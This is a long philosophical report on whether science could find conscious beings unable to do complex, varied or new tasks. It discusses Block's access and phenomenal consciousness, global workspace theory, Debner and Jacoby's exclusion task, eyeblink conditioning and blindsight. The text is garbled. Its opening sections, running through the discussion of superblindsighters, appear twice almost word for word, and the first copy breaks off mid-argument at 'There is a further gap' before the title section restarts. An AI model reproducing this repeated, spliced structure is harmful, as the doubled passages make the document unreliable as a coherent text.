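# Could Science Discover Conscious Beings That Cannot Do Complex, Varied or New Tasks?

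## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Philosophers and scientists have not settled whether a conscious being must also be able to do complex, varied or new tasks. Ordinary waking people have experiences, and they can also plan a journey, change their minds and deal with a flat tyre. Many philosophers and scientists think that anything that has experiences must be able to act flexibly, and that later research is unlikely to find an exception. Others reply that flexible behaviour is only how observers recognise consciousness, so a being that can do almost nothing might still have experiences. The candidates include people with severe brain damage, newborns, simple animals and pieces of living brain tissue.

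The answer matters for moral status, because anyone who thinks experience requires flexible behaviour will conclude that a being without such behaviour cannot suffer. Consciousness alone may not settle moral status. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that a conscious system might have no moral claims if its experiences were neither good nor bad for it, and Coefficient Giving's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* allows for criteria other than consciousness.

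### Consciousness and flexible capacity

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) gave the usual formula, that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for the being itself. For example, there is something it is like to have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. The formula identifies the phenomenon without analysing it. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) admits that he cannot give a non-circular definition of phenomenal consciousness, and uses examples instead, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain.

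Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight so that chimpanzees can qualify. The two kinds of consciousness normally occur together, but Block thinks one can occur without the other. Suppose someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, she heard it all along, so the noise was phenomenally conscious, but she gained access to it only at noon. He relies on introspection for this, and a sceptic can answer that before noon her brain was processing the sound without her experiencing it.

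The drill case concerns one state of a person who is fully capable throughout. Philosophers use "state consciousness" for whether a particular pain or perception is conscious, and "creature consciousness" for whether a dog or a human being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several senses of creature consciousness, including being awake and being able to sense and respond to the world. This report uses another sense, in which a conscious being is one that has at least one phenomenally conscious state. In Block's example, a person in dreamless sleep who then feels a pain is to that extent conscious.

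Flexible capacity is the ability to carry out complex tasks, vary one's response with the circumstances and handle new situations. Cooking three dishes so that they are ready at the same time is complex because the task has many parts that depend on each other. Talking quietly to a friend in a library and loudly to the same friend on a building site is variable behaviour, because the act changes with the surroundings while the aim stays the same. Getting into the house after the key has snapped in the lock is a new task for someone who has never had to do it. These abilities all belong to intelligence as Seth (2025) uses the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where it refers to what a system can do.

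Something can do a complex task without varying it, as a music box does, or vary its response without doing anything complex, as a thermostat does. So a conscious being could fall short by lacking just one of these abilities, though the clearest exception to the thesis that conscious beings have flexible capacity would lack them all. The abilities also come in degrees. If flinching from a hot surface counts as varying a response, nearly every animal has this ability, and the thesis becomes hard to refute and not very informative.

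That thesis, the capacity claim, is that every conscious being has flexible capacity. Feeling a single pain is enough to make a being conscious, so one creature that felt one pain and could do nothing complex, varied or new would refute the claim.

### Three ways of being incapable

A being may fail at complex, varied or new tasks because its output is blocked while its thinking is intact. The standard example is complete locked-in syndrome, which leaves a patient with no voluntary movement. Chandaria and colleagues treat such a patient as conscious, with the underlying mental organisation preserved but no behavioural signs, a condition researchers call covert awareness. This doesn't contradict the capacity claim, because the patient has lost only the means of showing the capacity. The patient also keeps access consciousness, because Block requires only that a content be "poised" for use,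 and to be poised, as Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise*, is to be disposed to do something. A patient can keep that disposition without being able to act on it, as a pianist with both arms in plaster keeps the ability to play.

In other cases the being lacks the capacity itself, although its kind normally has it. Block imagines an animal in which damage has destroyed the centres of reasoning and rational control, but the systems that support experience still work. A newborn may be in a similar position because the capacity has not developed yet.

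And sometimes the whole kind lacks the capacity, as some very simple animals and artefacts presumably do.

Locked-in patients therefore cannot test the capacity claim, though they show the danger of judging by appearances. Brain-damaged animals, newborns and very simple systems can test it, but they would not all count against it equally. If Block's animal feels pain, a defender could still claim that consciousness occurs only in kinds of creature whose healthy adults are flexible. A conscious species that never had the capacity would refute that claim too.

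### The argument for the capacity claim

The case for expecting no exception has four steps.

1. In the known cases, consciousness goes together with flexible control.
2. The best explanation is that consciousness performs that control or requires it.
3. Later science usually refines well-supported links and seldom overturns them.
4. So later science will probably not recognise conscious beings that lack flexible capacity.

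The opening premise has considerable support. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on why consciousness evolved, Fitch, Allen and Roskies report widespread agreement that consciousness makes cognition more flexible. Global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, is consistent with this view.

The classic evidence comes from people in whom consciousness seems to fail. Wilder Penfield described epileptics who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, able to make few if any decisions for which they had no precedent. The philosopher John Searle concluded that consciousness gives behaviour its flexibility and creativity, since all of them had vanished together. Blindsight has prompted similar reasoning. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex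 say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when pressed to guess they do well on the location or direction of what is there. What they do not do is use the information unprompted. A thirsty patient, in a much-repeated example, will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block notes some poetic licence here, because these patients probably cannot make out a glass in the first place.)

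Block objects that both inferences conflate two notions of consciousness, experience and access. Penfield's walker threads his way through a crowd, so he presumably sees the people he avoids. Nobody has shown that his experience has gone or even faded, but his thinking and planning, which are matters of access, have plainly gone wrong. In blindsight, experience and access are both absent (if the patients are right about what they see), and the missing access is enough to explain the failure to reach. As teaching material from the Open University observes, the function of access is obvious, but it is much less clear what the felt quality of a state adds, since a sensor can trigger a withdrawal without any feeling.

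Still, Block does not claim to have refuted the explanation that missing experience causes the missing access. He considers it a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy. He also takes seriously the fact that nobody has found a "superblindsighter", a patient who could use information from the blind field at will while experiencing nothing there. Experience may be the medium through which access operates, like the liquid in a hydraulic computer, or the two may be one thing in nature under two descriptions.

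There is a further gap, and it seems to me more serious than the one Block found.

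## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Philosophers and scientists have not settled whether a conscious being must be able to do complex, varied or new tasks. Ordinary waking people clearly have experiences, and they can plan a journey, change their minds and deal with a flat tyre. Many think that anything with experiences must be able to act flexibly, and that later research is unlikely to find an exception. Others reply that flexible behaviour is only how observers recognise consciousness, so it remains open whether something could have experiences and be able to do almost nothing. Possible examples include people with severe brain damage, newborns, simple animals and pieces of living brain tissue.

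The answer matters for moral status, because anyone who thinks experience requires flexible behaviour will conclude that a being without such behaviour cannot suffer. Consciousness alone may not settle moral status, however. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that a conscious system might have no moral claims if its experiences were neither good nor bad for it. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, in its *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, leaves room for criteria other than consciousness.

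### Consciousness and flexible capacity

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. In the usual formula, from Nagel (1974), *What is it like to be a bat?*, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for the being itself. There is something it is like to have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. The formula identifies the phenomenon without analysing it. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and instead gives examples such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain.

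Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight, so that chimpanzees can have such states. The two kinds of consciousness normally occur together, but Block thinks one can occur without the other. In his example, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He relies on introspection for this, and a sceptic can answer that before noon her brain was processing the sound without her experiencing it.

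The drill case concerns one state of one person, who is fully capable throughout. Philosophers distinguish state consciousness, which a particular pain or perception can have, from creature consciousness, which a dog or a human being can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several senses of creature consciousness, including being awake and being able to sense and respond to the world. In the sense that matters here, a being is conscious if it has at least one phenomenally conscious state. Block's example is a person in dreamless sleep who then feels a pain and is to that extent conscious.

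Flexible capacity is the ability to carry out complex tasks, vary one's response with the circumstances and handle situations one has not met before. Cooking a dinner in which three dishes must be ready at once is complex because its many parts depend on each other. Talking quietly to a friend in a library and loudly to them on a building site is variable behaviour, because the act changes with the surroundings while the aim stays the same. Getting into the house after the key has snapped in the lock is novel to someone who has never had it happen. These abilities are all part of intelligence as Seth (2025) uses the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where it refers to what a system can do.

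Something can have one of these abilities without the others. A music box plays a complex tune without ever varying it, and a thermostat varies its response without doing anything complex. A being could therefore lack flexible capacity by lacking just one of the abilities, though the clearest exception to the thesis that conscious beings have flexible capacity would lack them all. The abilities also come in degrees. If flinching from a hot surface counts as varying one's response, then nearly every animal has that ability, and the thesis becomes hard to refute and we learn little from it.

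That thesis, the capacity claim, is that every conscious being has flexible capacity. It is a strong claim because feeling a single pain is enough to make a being conscious, so one creature that felt one pain and could do nothing complex, varied or new would refute it.

### Three ways of being incapable

A being may fail at complex, varied or new tasks because something blocks its output while its thinking is intact. The standard example is complete locked-in syndrome, which leaves a patient with no voluntary movement at all. Chandaria and colleagues treat the locked-in patient as conscious, with the underlying mental organisation preserved but none of the behavioural signs. This is called covert awareness. It doesn't contradict the capacity claim, because the patient still has the capacity and has lost only the means of showing it. The patient also keeps access consciousness. Block requires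 only that a content be "poised" for use, and Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise* that to be poised is to be disposed to do something. A patient can keep that disposition while being unable to act on it.

In other cases the being lacks the capacity itself, although its kind normally has it. Block imagines an animal in which damage has destroyed the centres of reasoning and rational control, but the systems that support experience still work. A newborn may be in a similar position because the capacity has not developed yet.

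And sometimes the whole kind lacks the capacity, as some very simple animals and artefacts presumably do.

Locked-in patients therefore cannot test the capacity claim, although they show the danger of judging by appearances. Brain-damaged animals, newborns and very simple systems can test it, but some would be stronger counterexamples than others if they were conscious. If Block's animal feels pain, a defender could still claim that consciousness occurs only in kinds of creature that are flexible when healthy and grown. A conscious species that never had the capacity would refute this weaker claim as well.

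### The argument for the capacity claim

The case for expecting no exception has four steps.

1. In the known cases, consciousness goes together with flexible control.
2. The best explanation is that consciousness performs that control or requires it.
3. Later science usually refines well-supported links and seldom overturns them.
4. So later science will probably not recognise conscious beings that lack flexible capacity.

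The opening premise has considerable support. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on why consciousness evolved, Fitch, Allen and Roskies report widespread agreement that consciousness makes cognition more flexible. This is consistent with global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

The classic evidence comes from people in whom consciousness seems to fail. Wilder Penfield described epileptics who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, able to make few if any decisions for which they had no precedent. The philosopher John Searle concluded that consciousness gives behaviour its flexibility and creativity, since consciousness and flexibility had vanished together. Blindsight has prompted similar reasoning. Some patients with damage to the primary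 visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when pressed to guess they do well on the location or direction of what is there. What they do not do is use the information unprompted. A thirsty patient, in a much-repeated example, will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block notes some poetic licence here, because these patients probably cannot make out a glass in the first place.)

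Block objects that both inferences confuse the two notions of consciousness, experience and access. Penfield's walker makes his way through a crowd, so he presumably sees the people in it. His thinking and planning, that is, his access, are plainly impaired, but nobody has shown that his experience has disappeared or even faded. In blindsight, experience and access are both absent (if the patients are right about what they see), and the missing access alone explains the failure to reach. According to teaching material from the Open University, it is obvious what access is for but much less obvious what the felt quality of a state adds, because a sensory state could trigger a reaction without any feeling.

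Still, Block does not claim to have refuted the explanation that missing experience causes the missing access. He considers it a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy. He also takes seriously that there seem to be no "superblindsighters", patients who could use information from the blind field at will while having no visual experience of it. Experience may be the medium through which access operates, like the liquid in a hydraulic computer, or the two may be one thing in nature under two descriptions.

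Even if Searle were right about the epileptics, his cases would not establish the capacity claim, which is that consciousness needs flexibility. They start with people who lack consciousness and find that they also lack flexibility, which shows at most that flexibility needs consciousness. Similarly, a car needs fuel to move but can have fuel without moving. To support the capacity claim, researchers would have to start with beings that lack flexibility and show that they also lack experience.

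Saying that consciousness is *for* control doesn't help much either. Fitch and colleagues illustrate biological function with feathers. Ostriches can't fly, but they descend from birds that did, and they still have wing feathers. If consciousness evolved to guide flexible action, it might likewise persist in an injured animal, or a lineage, that had lost the capacity for such action. Losing flexible control would guarantee the loss of consciousness only if consciousness simply is a kind of flexible control.

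The premise about the history of science is weaker than it looks, because refining a link can mean discovering that what seemed to be one thing is two. Block's example is heat. Experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used one term, roughly "degree of heat", for what physicists now separate into heat and temperature. One source came out hotter when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but another came out hotter when they tested how much ice each could melt in a given time. Later physicists kept nearly all of these observations but dropped the assumption that both tests measured the same quantity. Fitch and colleagues, who are much friendlier to a functional account of consciousness than Block is, also expect the definition of consciousness to change with further research, as the concept of life did. This gives us some reason to trust the observed link between experience and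 control in ordinary people, but less reason to extend it to every possible being.

### The counterargument

The rival argument starts from how anyone comes to know about consciousness in the first place.

1. Observers detect consciousness in others mainly through behaviour, and above all through what people report.
2. A sign of something need not be part of what that thing is.
3. So observers would probably have overlooked a conscious being without flexible behaviour, and the list of known cases would look just as it does now.
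4. The known cases therefore say little about whether such beings exist.

Few people dispute that observers rely on behaviour to judge whether a being is conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness* describes report as the most straightforward benchmark for telling a conscious state from a nonconscious one. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, agree that observers rely on behaviour but add that it misleads in both directions. A sleepwalker may walk and talk while experiencing little or nothing, and a motionless sleeper may be having a vivid dream. On this view flexible behaviour is a marker, an observable feature that makes it more likely that a being is conscious but doesn't define consciousness. Nagel similarly grants that experiences cause behaviour but denies that this is all there is to them, and he doubts that being conscious implies anything about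 how an organism behaves.

The strong part of the argument is its inference that if science would overlook conscious beings without flexible capacity, then failing to find them is little evidence that they don't exist. Similarly, a net with a two-inch mesh catches no one-inch fish, even if the lake is full of them. But the argument gives no reason to believe that such beings exist. It only removes one piece of evidence against them.

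Fitch and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that natural selection acts only on outward effects, so if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must at some point have changed what animals did. This argument is persuasive for healthy animals in the lineages where consciousness evolved. It is weaker for a damaged brain and does not apply to something that did not evolve.

Block's later paper, *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, suggests a method that might help find conscious beings that cannot do complex, varied or new tasks. Researchers would first identify the kind of neural process that underlies experience in clear cases, where subjects are confident and nobody has reason to doubt them. They would then look for the same kind of process where the subject has no access to it. But every clear case is a person with flexible capacity,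 so a defender of the capacity claim can always say that the process produces experience only alongside that capacity.

### Necessary conditions and kinds of possibility

The capacity claim is that flexible capacity is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. The claim could still be true if a machine could do everything a person can and felt nothing. It is also compatible with Tononi and Koch's examples of complicated things that people seem to do without consciousness, such as typing rapidly or adjusting their grip to an object.

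"Could there be such a being?" is also ambiguous. Something is conceivable if a description of it contains no contradiction, naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it, and actual if it exists. A stone that falls upwards when dropped is conceivable but not naturally possible. A mountain of solid gold may well be naturally possible, but nobody expects to find one. Block offers his brain-damaged animal chiefly as something conceivable, and the same is true of thought experiments about beings that never act. These cases count against the view that the capacity claim is true by definition, but not against the four-step argument, whose conclusion is only that science will probably find no exception. Chandaria and colleagues draw a similar distinction about intelligence. They hold that it is logically independent of consciousness, but that the two may in fact be correlated because the same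 architecture may serve both.

The laws of nature might allow conscious beings that cannot do complex, varied or new tasks, depending on which theory of consciousness is correct. On functional theories, consciousness depends on what a system's processes do, while on structural theories it depends on the system's internal causal structure, whatever the system does. Tononi and Koch defend the best-known structural theory, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with irreducible cause-effect structure, and they accept that some very simple systems would be conscious. If they are right, the capacity claim is false. The claim could still be false if a functional theory is correct, because the relevant process might run in a system too small or too damaged to do any such task.

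## What conscious processing adds in human experiments

The best evidence about what consciousness does comes from experiments that compare how the same person responds to things she is aware of and things she is not. If people can do things with a word they consciously saw that they cannot do with a word that influenced them without their awareness, the difference may show what consciousness contributes. Global workspace theory gives the clearest reason to expect that this contribution involves new tasks.

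### How a global workspace works

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988, and Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed how a brain might implement it. Take a driver who suddenly notices that the fuel light has come on, an example from Dehaene, Lau and Kouider's *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*

1. Many specialised processes run in the driver's brain at once. Some track the lane markings, others follow the voice on the radio, and one registers a small orange light. Each works fast and without consciousness, mostly on its own kind of information.
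2. The processes compete. Attention amplifies the activity that represents the light until it draws in neurons with long-distance connections across the brain, and this activity shuts out its rivals. Only one content can win at a time, which is why people see an ambiguous picture one way or the other and never both ways at once.
3. The long-distance neurons broadcast the winning content. It becomes available to processes that had no part in detecting the light, such as memory, evaluation and planning.
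4. The driver can now use the information in almost anything she is able to do. She can mention it to her passenger, or remember that she passed a petrol station two miles back.

Dehaene and Naccache postulate that people experience this general availability as a conscious state. Their account of experience depends on this postulate. Block calls such availability "access", so someone who shares his distinction between access and experience can accept all four steps as an account of access and still ask whether the two are the same.

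The link with novelty comes from the fourth step. In a familiar situation, some specialised process already has a response ready and can produce it quickly without any broadcast. In a new situation, no single process has the answer, and the useful information may sit in processes that have never worked together. Shanahan's *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* discusses Betty, a crow that needed a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube and made one by bending a straight piece of wire, the only material she had. Her brain had to combine what she knew about bending things with what she knew about getting food with tools, though nothing in the situation indicated that the two were relevant to each other.

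A brain can't prepare for such cases one at a time. A hundred specialised processes can form 4,950 different pairs and more than 10³⁰ different groups, far too many for each to have its own circuit. If every process connects to a common hub, a hundred connections let any group exchange information. Shanahan's "connective core" is roughly such a hub. It doesn't guarantee good results, and Shanahan admits that he once removed the U-bend from under his sink and then poured its dirty contents back down the plughole, even though the U-bend was no longer there to carry them away.

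Dehaene and Naccache think three abilities require consciousness: keeping information in mind for some time, combining operations in a new way, and starting an intentional action unprompted. Experimenters have tested all three, as well as the related idea that people can resist an influence only if they are conscious of it.

### Resisting an influence

Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, tested this idea with a word game. In their first experiment they analysed the answers of 20 students. On each trial, three items flashed up one after another in the same place, and the student then completed a three-letter stem aloud as a five-letter word. The stem "tab", for example, could become "table", "tabby" or "taboo". On the trials that mattered, the middle item was one of the possible answers and stayed on the screen for either 50 or 500 milliseconds. A word shown for 50 milliseconds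 between other words is hard to see. In one block of trials the students had to use a word from the sequence if they could, and in the other they had to avoid all the words in the sequence.

| Time on screen | Gave the word when told to use it | Gave the word when told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 63% | 50% |
| 500 milliseconds | 96% | 10% |

Students gave the word 34% of the time even when it had not appeared. Students who saw a forbidden word would avoid it, pushing the rate below 34%, as happened with the long exposure. With the short exposure the rate rose to 50%, so the word must have influenced students who had not seen it. Earlier studies had found only that an unseen word made a *permitted* answer more likely, so a sceptic could reply that people had glimpsed it.

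Debner and Jacoby also estimated the size of each influence. Let C be the probability that a student consciously perceives the word, and U the probability that unconscious influence and ordinary guessing together are enough to produce it. If the two are independent, then

told to use it: C + U(1 − C)

told to avoid it: U(1 − C)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives C, and dividing the lower line by 1 − C gives U. On average, C was 0.10 and U was 0.58 for the short exposure, while C was 0.80 and U was 0.76 for the long exposure. These averages cover only 14 students, because the other six made no mistakes with the long exposure, so calculating their U would have meant dividing by zero.

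The longer exposure raised U as well as C, so students may have failed to control the influence of the brief words because the signal was weak, whether or not they were conscious of it. Debner and Jacoby partly addressed this worry in three further experiments that divided students' attention. In one, students added two digits that flanked the word while it was on the screen. Dividing attention reduced C and left U unchanged.

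A harder problem is that this method counts a word as consciously perceived only to the extent that students can follow the instruction about it, so its results aren't independent evidence that control needs consciousness. People's own reports help with this. Seth (2008) says in *Functions of Consciousness* that people in studies of this type usually manage to exclude the words they report seeing and tend to fail with the words they don't.

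Seth also reports an objection by the philosopher David Rosenthal. A student who hasn't seen the word is aware that she hasn't seen it, and the instructions then allow her to say the first suitable word that comes to mind. If that word is "table", she has done exactly what the experimenters asked. Rosenthal seems to be right, since Debner and Jacoby did give that instruction. The student shows no lack of flexibility, because she responds sensibly to the situation as she understands it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that information can affect a person's response while she is unable to apply her current instructions to it. Even this claim may have exceptions, since Seth mentions studies in which hypnotised people excluded things they reported no experience of.

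### Bridging a gap in time

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, studied one of the simplest forms of learning. A person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in the eye, and after enough repetitions she blinks at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second to a second before the puff, so the brain has to retain some information about the tone until the puff comes.

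After the session, the researchers used a questionnaire to find out who had noticed which sound went with the puff. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* summarises this and two later studies from Squire's group as showing that people who had not noticed the relation still learnt it by the delay procedure, but not by the trace procedure. This fits the view that consciousness is needed to keep information in mind. But each group had at most seven people.

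Squire's group then tried to manipulate people's awareness of the relation. A distracting task that kept people from noticing it disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, while telling people the relation in advance made trace conditioning easier. However, people who knew the relation but had to do the distracting task also did badly, so knowing it was evidently not enough. The distraction may have disrupted trace conditioning by taking up the attention people needed to retain the tone, rather than by keeping them from noticing the relation.

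*Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) reports two experiments that followed the same procedure but got a different result. Only the people who had noticed the relation learnt it, with or without the gap. This weakens the link between consciousness and sophisticated abilities, even though it seems at first to make consciousness more important. If awareness accompanies even the simplest blink conditioning, it is no special sign of being able to do anything difficult.

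Everyone in these studies was awake, heard the sounds and felt the puffs. The participants called "unaware" had only failed to notice one relation between the sounds and the puffs, so the studies compare conscious people who knew about that relation with conscious people who didn't. Anyone who wants to use learning as a marker of consciousness in animals would need a further argument linking this difference in knowledge to whether an animal experiences anything at all.

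### Combining two steps

Experiments on combining operations come closest to the idea of a new task. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, asked participants to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then judge whether the result was larger or smaller than five. If the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add, the right answer was "larger", although 4 is smaller than five. Participants could do each step on its own with a digit they had not consciously perceived, but they could not do the two steps in sequence.

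Chaining was slow and error-prone even when participants could see the digit. The comparison began before the addition had finished, and at first it used the digit on the screen instead of the sum. Global workspace theory offers a natural explanation of why the sequence should need consciousness. The result of the addition has to reach the process that does the comparing, and in the theory, broadcasting carries it there.

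A single unconscious step can still follow an arbitrary rule. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which people pressed a button with one hand if a number was larger than five and with the other hand if it was smaller. An unseen number shown just before the visible one sped up the response when both called for the same hand, and it activated the motor cortex on the corresponding side. The participants had learned the link between number size and hand from a spoken instruction shortly before, and their brains then applied it to numbers they never saw. So a person can apply a new rule unconsciously once she has consciously understood it.

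Unconscious processing also affects control. Dehaene and colleagues cite evidence that an unseen cue can affect the frontal brain mechanisms that inhibit a movement or select a task. People can apparently also learn from rewards when the cue or the reward is too brief to see. These effects tend to be small, variable and short-lived, so consciousness may still be needed for stable control. But researchers can no longer say that only conscious processes influence inhibition, and they make that claim about fewer functions than they did thirty years ago.

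If Sklar et al. (2012) are right, even fewer tasks require consciousness. They used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a person from seeing a picture shown to the other, often for a second or more. This gives unconscious processes much more time than a 50-millisecond flash does. They conclude that people can read expressions of several words and do effortful arithmetic without awareness. Earlier work had found unconscious addition only in single-operation problems with sums up to six.

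Psychologists still dispute how far unconscious processes can combine several pieces of information, and this one set of experiments does not overturn the chaining result. If Sklar et al. are right, though, unconscious processes can do more than workspace theorists think, and there is less reason to believe that flexible control needs consciousness. The capacity claim, which is the converse, would lose some of its support but could still be true.

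### Acting on what one cannot see

*Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008) combines the exclusion task with blindsight, in which people guess correctly about things they say they don't see. A striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of patient GY's visual field, and he had to name the opposite location. He managed this in his normal field. In his blind field he tended to name the place where the pattern really was, and he made *more* mistakes as the contrast of the pattern increased. A stronger signal had a stronger effect on his answer, but he could not turn it round as the rule required. (Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe his performance as being at chance, which would suggest that the signal had no effect. The original report describes a systematic error.)

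People with blindsight sometimes use blind-field information unprompted. They can make suitable grasping movements, and *Unconscious knowledge* cites a patient who walked around obstacles when nobody had asked him to avoid anything. Derrien and colleagues also mention a monkey without a primary visual cortex that developed extensive visually guided behaviour after daily training. Workspace theorists can fairly reply that steering around a chair is an old routine, for which the brain has dedicated pathways, but this means that the evidence concerns only some kinds of spontaneous action.

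The larger dispute is over whether blindsight is unconscious at all. Phillips argues that the patients have severely degraded conscious vision and deny seeing anything because they are very cautious about what they call seeing. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual blindsight findings in patient GR, then concluded from a third experiment that GR's correct guesses reflected degraded but conscious vision. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients with cerebral blindness reported some experience connected with stimuli in the blind field (one said, "I could sense there was movement"), though four did so on fewer than a tenth of trials.

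Caution probably doesn't explain everything. Some patients are better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether anything was there, even after researchers correct for the difference between the tasks. Derrien and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the information really is unconscious, though they accept that the patients are also unusually cautious.

If Phillips is right, patients with blindsight are conscious of what is in the blind field but still make little use of it. Blindsight would then be an example of experience that contributes very little to behaviour, which is the opposite of what it is usually taken to show.

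Derrien and colleagues discuss similar evidence from a condition called "blindsense". In one study, half the patients could tell that something was present in their blind field, through a feeling they did not describe as visual, but they did no better than chance on forced-choice tests of detecting or identifying it. Blindsense seems to be reported experience without the corresponding ability, the reverse of blindsight. The concept is new, and researchers still debate it. The patients could also report the feeling, so they had some access to it.

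### Whether being conscious adds anything

Rosenthal's objection to the exclusion task is part of a more general argument, which he made in 2008. He holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought that she is in that state. A thirst she doesn't notice can send her to the kitchen just as one she notices can. Noticing the thirst adds only the effects of the further thought, such as being able to say that she is thirsty, and Rosenthal expects these effects to be minor compared with those of the thirst itself.

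Some of the evidence in Seth's review supports him. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs and then explained their choice, but on some trials the experimenters had secretly swapped the pictures. Sometimes people failed to notice and gave plausible reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, so the reasons they were conscious of could not have produced the choice. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, brain activity leading up to a spontaneous hand movement began about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. Seth is cautious about this result because the movement was very simple and the participants had consciously taken in the instructions beforehand.

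The experiments on exclusion and chaining count against Rosenthal's view, because people could do less with information they had not consciously seen. He can answer that the conscious and unconscious conditions never differ in consciousness alone. A word that people see has usually been on the screen longer or received more attention, and these differences might explain the better performance. Seth doubts that researchers can ever fully separate the mechanisms that make a state conscious from those behind its other effects. So the experiments establish that consciousness usually accompanies certain kinds of processing, but it remains uncertain whether consciousness is responsible for them.

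If being conscious adds little, as Rosenthal holds, then a being's inability to do complex, varied or new tasks is poor evidence that it lacks consciousness. But his theory also requires a conscious being to have thoughts about its own mental states. A very simple animal may be unable to have such thoughts, which is a different reason to doubt that it is conscious.

### From conscious states to conscious beings

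Seth, following Rosenthal, distinguishes between what an organism gains by being conscious and what a particular mental state gains by being conscious, and warns that we can't infer one from the other. The human experiments are all about particular states. Everyone who took part could plan, talk and cope with surprises throughout. The student who blurts out "table" can't exclude a word she hasn't seen, but she can exclude one that stays on the screen for half a second. GY could apply the rule of opposites in his good field. In each case the experimenters varied whether one piece of information reached abilities that the person already had.

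Getting from these results to the capacity claim would take two more assumptions. The first is that every conscious state can contribute to such abilities. The experiments can't establish this, because researchers mostly rely on reports and deliberate actions to tell whether an experience is conscious, and so would have classed as unconscious any experience that the person could not use.

The other assumption is that a being can be conscious only if it has such abilities and its states can reach them. By analogy, if a factory's staff change what they are doing only when a message goes out over the loudspeakers, the loudspeakers are necessary for coordinating work in that factory. It doesn't follow that loudspeakers can't operate in a shed with two people who can't do much.

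A defender of the capacity claim can reply that the experiments support global workspace theory, and that the theory applies to beings as well as to states. If consciousness is broadcasting, a conscious being needs a workspace and some processes to receive what it broadcasts. This is the best way to connect the human evidence with the capacity claim, but its strength depends on how the theory does in experiments that test it against its rivals. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't obviously require much flexibility. A system with four specialised processes has only eleven possible combinations of two or more, whereas Shanahan's crow could draw on a vast number. Such a small system could broadcast everything it detected and still have almost no new responses available, which is why very small workspaces are a difficulty for the theory.

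Dehaene and colleagues make an evolutionary argument about whole organisms. They hypothesise that the workspace evolved to solve problems like the one thirsty elephants face when they walk straight to a water hole from as far as 50 kilometres away. The elephants have to pool what they sense and remember, choose one destination and stick to it. Bacteria may make their simpler decisions through unconscious competition between separate systems. The hypothesis may well explain why workspaces exist, but it leaves open what a damaged, immature or very small workspace could do.

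One can accept a special role for conscious processing and still reject the capacity claim. Mogi (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy*, suggests that some computations, including the robust handling of new contexts, may be practically impossible without consciousness. He also thinks that some states of consciousness occur without any outward sign of intelligence. His example is newborns, who he says are conscious but cannot hold a conversation or work out what someone else believes. However, Mogi assumes that newborns are conscious, and a determined defender of the capacity claim would want evidence for this.

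## Open-ended learning as the mark of conscious animals

Everyone in the human experiments was flexible, whereas animal species differ in what they can do. But animals can't say what they experience, so anyone who infers experience from an ability needs a reason to think the two are connected. The most popular reason comes from evolution.

### Why consciousness should show in behaviour

Fitch and colleagues argue that if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must have changed what animals did, so researchers should be able to find the change. They use pain as an example. A reflex could pull an animal's foot off a thorn without any feeling. But suppose the feeling of pain teaches animals to avoid the place where they got hurt. An animal without that feeling would pull its foot away just as fast but return to the same place the next day.

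Consciousness may benefit animals mainly by letting them adapt faster. Lacalli argues in *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024) that a species with fixed reflexes can replace a bad response only over many generations, whereas a conscious animal can change its response within its lifetime. He accepts that some nonconscious mechanism could in principle do this equally well.

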